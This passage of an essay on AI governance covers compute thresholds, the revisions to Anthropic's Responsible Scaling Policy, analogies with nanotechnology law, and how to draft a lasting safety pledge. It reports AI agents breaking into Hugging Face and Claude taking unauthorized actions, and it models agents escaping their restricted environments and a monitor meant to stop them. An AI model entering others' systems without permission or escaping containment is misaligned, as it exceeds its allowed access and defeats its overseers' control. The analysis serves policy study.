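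The final version has a reasonable defence. Deciding whom a law binds is a political choice, elected legislators can answer for it, and companies can see a change coming. An official who could redefine the law every year might also face pressure every year to narrow it. But the law lets a large developer rewrite its own safety framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, while the state needs about a year to correct the number that decides which models the law covers.

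### The European Commission's power over the threshold

The EU's AI Act gives the power to an executive body, as California's July draft had. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It does this through a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. Either the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them objects.

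The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, so it does not have to lower the threshold for everyone to deal with one small, dangerous model.

The Commission appears not to have used its power to change the threshold, which is still the 10²⁵ operations that negotiators agreed in December 2023. The duties on these models began only in August 2025, and fines a year later, so the delay is not yet strong evidence of neglect. But the case for changing it is strong, because reasoning models have weakened the link between compute and ability, and the number of models above the threshold is growing.

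### What European specialists expected

Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi to survey specialists, who ranked powers to update the AI Act above technology-neutral wording. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in several rounds, see how the group answered and move towards agreement. A Policy Delphi uses similar rounds to bring out disagreements.

Of the 203 people invited in April 2024, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. The panel saw only general findings from the first round, so the second was closer to a follow-up survey than to a chance to reconsider their answers.

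In the first round, 81 percent of respondents thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. They were much less sure whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof as general-purpose models improved, with 34 percent thinking it likely, 24 percent unlikely, and 43 percent choosing the middle option. One respondent was hopeful about the Act's powers of amendment but added, "In the past, updates have been slow, however."

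In the second round, 80 percent of the panel rejected continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself through standards and codes of practice. The panel was divided on whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, with 58 percent in favour and 21 percent against. It also split over whether other countries would copy Europe's rules and whether international cooperation should concentrate on the most advanced models. The panel had only 19 people, so each answer accounts for about five percentage points, and a panel with more company staff might have supported self-regulation more.

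Ojanen and colleagues concluded that rules last when authorities have the money and political backing to enforce and update them, but noted that this backing can weaken. A power to revise a law can also be used to loosen it. In 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, and Ojanen and colleagues feared it would take away some of the tools needed for enforcement.

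### A policy that its author can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest-running test of a commitment that its author can revise. The company published it in September 2023 to set out the safeguards it would put in place as its models became more dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the policy as the first of its kind and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

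Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. No outsider can veto a change, and the company does not have to give advance notice. By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions, five of them since February.

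The main rewrites changed the role of compute, the abilities that counted as dangerous, and the company's promise to hold back:

| Version | Role of compute | Abilities that mattered | Promise to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months, with a sixfold safety margin | Help with weapons of mass destruction; copying itself and surviving without human help | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an "extreme emergency" |
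| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests at every fourfold rise, or after six months of improvements; no fixed margin | Automating AI research added; self-copying only prompts further tests | Same promise, with a wider exception for careless rivals |
| 3.0, February 2026 | None; risk reports every three to six months | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Conditional on Anthropic's lead or its rivals' safeguards |

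The AI Act and SB 53 use compute to define danger, but this policy used it to schedule tests. "Effective compute" counts better methods as well as more operations, and the safety margin was a rough forecast. If a model's effective compute could still grow sixfold before the model became dangerous, testing again after a fourfold rise should catch the danger in time.

In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then dropped the fixed margin and lengthened the testing interval, explaining that a three-month deadline led to rushed work. That reason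 is sensible, but the company had still loosened a rule soon after missing it.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy removed a promise to protect less dangerous models against distillation, on the ground that their abilities had not reached harmful levels. Sixteen months later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its third safety level, ASL-3, to a model, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the level had to stop. It argued that theft by a few employees contributed little to the risks that the level addressed.

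The definition of automated AI research has changed most often. Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could fit two years of progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. In its example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9, so two years of progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

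In July Anthropic added that AI must speed up progress compared with the past. Suppose that without AI tools progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, and that AI restores it to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain would otherwise take two years, but it hasn't crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown from other causes may continue to cancel the gain. Someone concerned with how much research AI has taken over from humans could reasonably want an alarm at that point. The definition's second test is whether models could replace all of the company's researchers at a comparable cost, but that is very hard to meet.

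### The pause that became conditional

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that wording. The company remained committed to its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, but it moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

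Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Fixed lists of controls for future models had also proved too rigid. Williams and Freund report another reason, that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

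On 10 February Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the duty. Defenders of the change can argue that a threshold nobody can measure is a poor trigger, and critics can argue that a company close to triggering a burdensome duty has a reason to find the threshold unmeasurable. Anthropic did voluntarily publish a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6.

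The old policy also had an escape clause, but the new one reverses the default when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Under the old policy, it would have kept its strict safeguards, because it could relax them only if it found that a rival lacked equivalent ones. Under the new policy, it need not adopt the stricter safeguards until it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals can make a good case for safety, or clear evidence that it is well ahead. Companies keep much of this information secret, so Anthropic will often be uncertain, and the new policy favours going ahead when it is.

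Critics thought the change showed how little voluntary commitments can be relied on. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* called it part of a trend in which companies weaken their promises as the profits at stake grow. Chris Painter of METR saw a more worrying cause, saying in a TIME report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that the company had moved into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

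Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last because it was honest. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that independent review is required only in narrow circumstances. It could have promised more without giving up much, such as board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

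Their argument for honesty is convincing about Anthropic in 2026, which had to choose between an admission and a promise it did not expect to keep. It is less reassuring about such promises in general. Anthropic kept the policy while doing so was fairly easy, and changed it before its most demanding requirements took effect. Publishing the change lost the company some trust and brought bad press, which it evidently preferred to a possible pause.

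Within months, two companies paused some training anyway. OpenAI committed to a two-week halt in reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped work in some training environments to add real-time monitoring and better isolate its tests. Anthropic's policy no longer committed it to a general pause, though version 3.1 had confirmed that the company was free to choose one.

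Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited an open letter, endorsed by both companies, that asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked for the next pause to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". The original Responsible Scaling Policy had promised that kind of pause, in which a company stops because its safeguards are not ready, before anything has gone wrong.

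## Drafting an AI safety commitment that outlasts a change in the technology

People can repair a failed commitment if they have the power to revise it. Careful drafting might prevent some failures, and several writers have looked to nanotechnology for lessons about AI.

### How far the comparison holds

Andrew Maynard co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. In 2023 he and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation that the AI field was not applying what nanotechnology had taught. Their argument has four steps:

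1. Both technologies promised to transform the economy, and both raised fears about jobs, safety and even human extinction, which in nanotechnology meant grey goo.
2. In the 2000s, officials and researchers consulted people outside the field, and the partnerships and standards that followed helped nanotechnology to thrive.
3. AI policy has relied on company chiefs and technical experts.
4. So AI developers and governments should consult other people early and often.

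The second step is weak. Maynard and Dudley recall protests against nanotechnology and even a bombing campaign against researchers, but most people took little interest in the subject, so it is hard to credit consultation with the technology's smooth arrival. Their advice also covers who should help write a rule but not how to word it.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, Dionne begins with nanotechnology's successes, such as chips, car batteries and vaccines. Dionne counts anything smaller than 1,000 nanometres as nanoscale, ten times the limit in European law, so experts still disagree about the boundaries of this older technology.

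Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, examined 49 policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2018. Some treated AI's risks as similar to those of earlier technologies, while a European Parliament document said that not even the internet could serve as a starting point. Ulnicane and colleagues think that AI policy can learn from earlier technologies. They also found that many documents warned against regulating a technology that nobody could define, but rarely applied the warning to codes of ethics. The Foresight Guidelines show that a voluntary code can be as wrong about a technology as a law can.

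Many nanotechnology products needed regulatory approval. The US Food and Drug Administration received 359 applications for drugs containing nanomaterials between 1970 and 2015, and it could judge each drug without defining nanotechnology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking, and these drugs support its argument because ordinary medicines law was enough to regulate them. But no American agency has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release, so older law is less likely to stop a dangerous one.

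The largest difference between nanotechnology and AI is that nobody has built the self-copying machines the Foresight drafters feared, while developers have built very capable AI. Singer and colleagues report in *Trust but Verify* that some of its risks have gone from hypothetical to documented within a year. Nanotechnology therefore gives no reason to expect that worries about powerful AI will come to nothing.

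### What early writers expected AI to be

AI did resemble nanotechnology in one respect: it arrived in an unexpected form. Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own design, then use its greater ability to improve it again. Its programmers would have to give it the right goals before it became too powerful to correct. Bostrom also considered other designs, including an "oracle" that only answers questions, which is similar to a chatbot.

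Drexler, who proposed the molecular assembler, criticised the picture of AI as a single self-improving program in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to develop many AI services, each for a limited task. Some would help with AI research, so progress could accelerate without any program rewriting itself. In 2004 he had similarly argued that output could grow fast without machines that copy themselves.

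Companies instead trained large neural networks to predict text, and one network turned out to be able to do many tasks. That generality is closer to Bostrom's picture than to Drexler's. Drexler came closer on AI research, since today's models speed up AI development mainly by writing code and running experiments alongside human engineers.

A rule from 2014 about programs that rewrite their own source code would have missed language models, which do not alter their own parameters in ordinary use. But a rule from the same year against letting an AI enter other people's computers without permission would apply to them today. Like the Foresight ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild, it has the advantage of being defined by what the machine does.

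Two technologies are a small sample, and writers on failed rules tend to choose clear examples. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes several laws that stopped working because a measurable feature no longer matched the lawmakers' purpose. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that they did not compare these with laws on settled technologies, so their cases show how such rules fail but not how often.

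### A clause to test

Suppose the leading AI companies sign this pledge:

> Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer will test it for dangerous abilities.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give a sentence very similar to the pledge as an example of a rule, which requires or forbids a specific action. They contrast rules with principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A speed limit is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. The pledge is short, and a company can tell before training whether it will apply. But it assumes a particular kind of AI, developed and sold in a particular way.

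### A capable model below the line

If a pledge covers only models trained above a compute threshold, a signatory could use better methods to train a model below it, with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that outperforms every model that was above the threshold when the companies signed. The pledge would not apply to the new model. This could happen within months, since the compute needed for a given ability has been falling about sixfold a year.

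The companies could keep moving the number, as the US government did with its export controls on supercomputers. Winter and Bullock recount that in 1991 the controls covered any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Officials had raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer served its purpose, but it stayed in force until 2006.

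A more durable fix is to make the duty apply if a model meets either of two conditions. The pledge could cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP "or of equivalent measured ability", meaning that it does as well on an agreed set of tests as the models that were above that threshold on the day of signing. Tying the comparison to a fixed date avoids the ambiguity of "current" in the White House pledges.

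This addition means more work for developers, who have to run the agreed tests on small models too, and the number of cheap models covered will grow every year. It also cannot replace the compute trigger for any duty that begins before training because, as Schuett and colleagues point out, abilities can appear unpredictably during training. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends using technical proxies sparingly and regulating uses and their effects. That works for a recruitment tool, but the drafters of the EU's AI Act found that it does not work for a general-purpose model.

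"Or equivalent" wording also makes the pledge vaguer. Two American copyright laws described by Winter and Bullock show what drafters gain and lose by it:

- The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital tape recorders in great detail and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. Tape recorders never became common, and a court found that an early MP3 player, which copied music from a hard drive, was outside the Act. The law was obsolete in less than six years.
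- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 aimed at "black boxes" for breaking copy protection but banned any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed for the purpose. Pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the ban to the software and even to links to it. That brought the law into tension with the right to free speech, which its drafters had not foreseen.

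Only the broad wording still applied after the technology changed form, but it also led to a ban on publishing computer code, which Congress had never debated. "Equivalent measured ability" is a compromise because it leaves the form of the model open but requires the models to be equivalent in measured ability.

The signatories can also state their purpose, which is to find dangerous abilities before they cause harm. Winter and Bullock recommend this because people tend to start treating a proxy as the goal. A company that knew its model was dangerous but below both triggers could not then claim to be keeping the pledge in spirit. But Winter and Bullock found little empirical evidence that purpose clauses work, and lawyers disagree about how far a judge should follow a law's purpose beyond its words. A voluntary pledge has no judge, so each company would interpret the purpose for itself.

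### Harm during internal testing

The duty still begins at release, so it would not have applied to the unreleased model among the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had a similar gap. It banned states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. Winter and Bullock explain that an object was not considered to be in orbit until it had circled the Earth. Similarly, a company does not have to test its best model under the pledge if it keeps the model unreleased.

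The signatories could replace "before releasing" with "before running the model with tools or network access". But a developer has to give a model some tools to find out whether it can break into computers, and how much protection that test needs depends on the answer.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, describes a way to write AI safety commitments that outlast a change in the technology. Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", and must delay its work if they are not ready. His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with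 a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience.

Nobody can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They can ask volunteers to carry out similar laboratory work with a harmless substance, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to learn which steps need the most help. Most often they use quicker, easier tests, such as questions on biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes might still be unable to help with a weapon, so the developer must investigate further or apply the safeguards early.

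A developer can act before it is certain that a model has a dangerous ability. Its pledge might read: "If tests of an earlier version suggest that a model is close to being able to break into outside computers, the developer will test it only on isolated machines." An earlier version is usually available because developers save versions of a model at intervals during training. Under this rule, some harmless models will go through slow, expensive tests. Testers may also underestimate a model on an isolated machine, since it may do worse without the internet.

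People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can sign the same if-then commitment, because those who expect nothing soon also expect to give up little by signing. Karnofsky himself acknowledges that the science is young, that testers can probably never rule out an ability completely, and that the method suits single catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

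The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals, and concludes that models have since met or nearly met them. It calls for a pause because nobody knows the right safeguards. The list is easier to write with hindsight, and a single odd test result could satisfy some of its triggers. But the post is right that a trigger is of little use when nobody knows what safeguards it should require.

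A list of tripwires can also miss a dangerous ability. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six abilities that might deserve advance preparation. As with the chemical weapons schedules, drafters can add a general clause to a list, such as "or another ability that could do comparable harm". The clause makes the commitment harder to apply, because someone must decide what is comparable before any harm has happened.

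### A group of agents acting together

A developer tests one copy of a model, finds it safe and then runs a thousand copies as agents on a shared project. Suppose that each agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out of its restricted environment. If the agents work independently, the chance that at least one of them escapes is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

If agents can exchange messages, one escape may quickly lead to others, and agents with different tools can divide a task that none could do alone. The old export controls failed for a similar reason when buyers linked permitted computers into a cluster.

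The drafters could name AI agents in the pledge, but they would then have to define them, which is risky. Winter and Bullock report that the definition in Nevada's first law on driverless cars, from 2011, accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. It is safer to require the developer to test the model "in the numbers, and with the tools and permissions, that it will have in use".

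That wording requires far too much testing. With ten possible group sizes, ten sets of tools and ten kinds of task there are already 1,000 combinations, and customers will invent others. A safety case is a way round this. Schuett and colleagues define it as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators of hazardous industries such as offshore oil have long required them. A safety case for the thousand agents might run as follows:

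1. The agents can reach the outside world only through one gateway.
2. The gateway refuses every request except those on a short approved list.
3. Independent specialists spent a month trying to get past it and failed.
4. If an agent tries, a monitor that the agents cannot alter stops all of them.
5. So the agents cannot enter anyone else's computers during this project.

This argument depends on the gateway and the monitor, and a reader can ask for better evidence about either. It does not depend on how many agents there are or how the developer trained them, so it would still hold after many changes in AI.

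Someone competent has to read a safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed the key dangers because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A developer that wants to release an AI model has at least as strong a reason to believe its own safety case.

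In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the best regime would limit risk and have outside assessors check each company's safety case. They concede that such judgments are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them. They would therefore start with cruder rules, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after it finishes training.

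A limit on risk also needs a number. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that each company stay below a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month. At that limit, one company's risk compounds to about 11 percent a year, and the combined risk from five companies, if their risks are independent, to about 45 percent a year. The limit sounds strict only because it is monthly. Nobody can yet estimate such a risk to within a percentage point, so in practice assessors would be judging the quality of an argument.

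### An open-weight release by a newcomer

A voluntary commitment, however well worded, does not bind a company that is founded after the signing and then trains a strong model and publishes its weights. To cover that company, the commitment has to become a law that applies to anyone who offers a covered model, or its weights, in the state that passes it.

Officials then need to know who the developers are. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments have concentrated on the content of rules and neglected the legal machinery for producing and applying them. Hadfield discusses registers of frontier models and a separate system for registering and identifying autonomous agents. Officials could also use a register of agents to find out who was running the agents involved in an incident like the one in the previous example.

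Registration adds paperwork, which burdens small companies most. Exempting them again leaves out newcomers, as the exemption for small manufacturers might have done with nanomaterials. A foreign developer can ignore the law. Officials could still act against websites and cloud companies in their jurisdiction that distribute the model, but people would find copies elsewhere.

Testers must remove the refusals before they test an open-weight model, because people can cheaply train them out once the model is published. The law could then forbid publication if the model is close to a tripwire.

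Karnofsky proposes a rule of this kind but doubts whether every tripwire justifies it, because a risk might be serious enough to require strict security for closed models but not to justify giving up the benefits of open ones. He also expects any given ability to become cheaper over time, so more developers will have it and fewer of them will follow the same practices. The ban would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it. The delay is useful if governments use the time to build other defences, such as checking who orders the materials for a biological weapon.

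### A model improved after testing

The developer tests a model, releases it, and then improves it every few weeks with further training. Each update is small, so nobody tests again. If each one improves the model's success rate on hard tasks by 5 percent of its previous value, ten of them together improve it by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63 percent.

If a law requires developers to test an AI system again after a "substantial" change, it should require them to compare each new version with the version last tested. If they compared it only with the one before, they could make a series of small changes and never have to test again.

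Companies may also design their updates to fall just short of what the law counts as a substantial change. Winter and Bullock describe how the chipmaker Nvidia modified its chips to comply with the American export controls of October 2022 and kept selling in China. The Commerce Department banned the modified chips a year later, in a rule that took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the new line, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Such a threat is credible only if the regulator can revise its own rules quickly.

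Karnofsky notes that different prompts or more tools can also bring out an ability that testers missed. The remedy is to give the safety case an expiry date. Unlike the expiry of a law, this does not favour the company bound by it, because the company may not keep running the model without a new safety case.

This is the most burdensome of the additions. Developers would have to keep reassessing old models as well as new ones, and a customer could lose a service because a report was late. Developers would also need an exemption to make urgent security repairs without waiting for approval, and a company could stretch it to cover improvements.

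### Principles or rules

With all these repairs, the clause reads:

> This law aims to find dangerous abilities in AI models before they cause harm. It applies to anyone who develops a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or one of equivalent measured ability, and who uses the model or offers it or its weights in this state. Before running the model with tools or network access, the developer must file a safety case covering the copies that will run together, their tools and their permissions. If tests suggest that the model is close to a listed ability, or to another that could do comparable harm, the developer must have the matching safeguards in place before going further. Nobody may publish the model's weights until independent testers, working without its built-in refusals, find that it is not close to any such ability. A safety case lapses after six months, or sooner if the model becomes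 measurably more able than the version it describes.

It has 153 words, where the pledge had 18, and a court would still need definitions of most of its terms. It also depends much more on judgment, because five attempts to make the rule last have turned much of it into a principle. A clerk could have checked the original pledge, but only an expert can decide whether a model is "close to" an ability or whether a harm is "comparable".

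Schuett and colleagues argue that rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. In their view, principles need less updating and leave room for better safety methods, but are harder to enforce and let each company decide what they require. They advise governments to begin mainly with principles for frontier AI, supervise companies closely, build up expert staff quickly, and write more rules as good practice becomes clear.

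They set out the assumptions behind this advice and accept that anyone who rejects those assumptions might prefer more rules. One is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. That is plausible, but an office with few experts may do neither well. Another is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are a handful of very large companies, which does not describe the newcomer in the fourth example.

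General wording can also cover too much. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer "without authorization". Winter and Bullock point out that, read literally, the Act criminalized breaking a website's terms of service or using a work computer for private purposes. Prosecutors brought such cases, and the courts later narrowed the Act's meaning. A small AI company could be similarly unsure what "comparable harm" covers until a regulator or a court had decided a few cases.

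Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma much like Collingridge's control dilemma, since early rules may entrench mistakes and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. One law can combine firm rules with principles. The requirements to register, to file a safety case and to renew it every six months can be firm rules from the start, because they do not depend on how AI works. The standard that a safety case must meet can begin as a principle and become more specific as assessors see more cases. A developer could then dispute whether its safety case was good enough, but not whether it had filed one.
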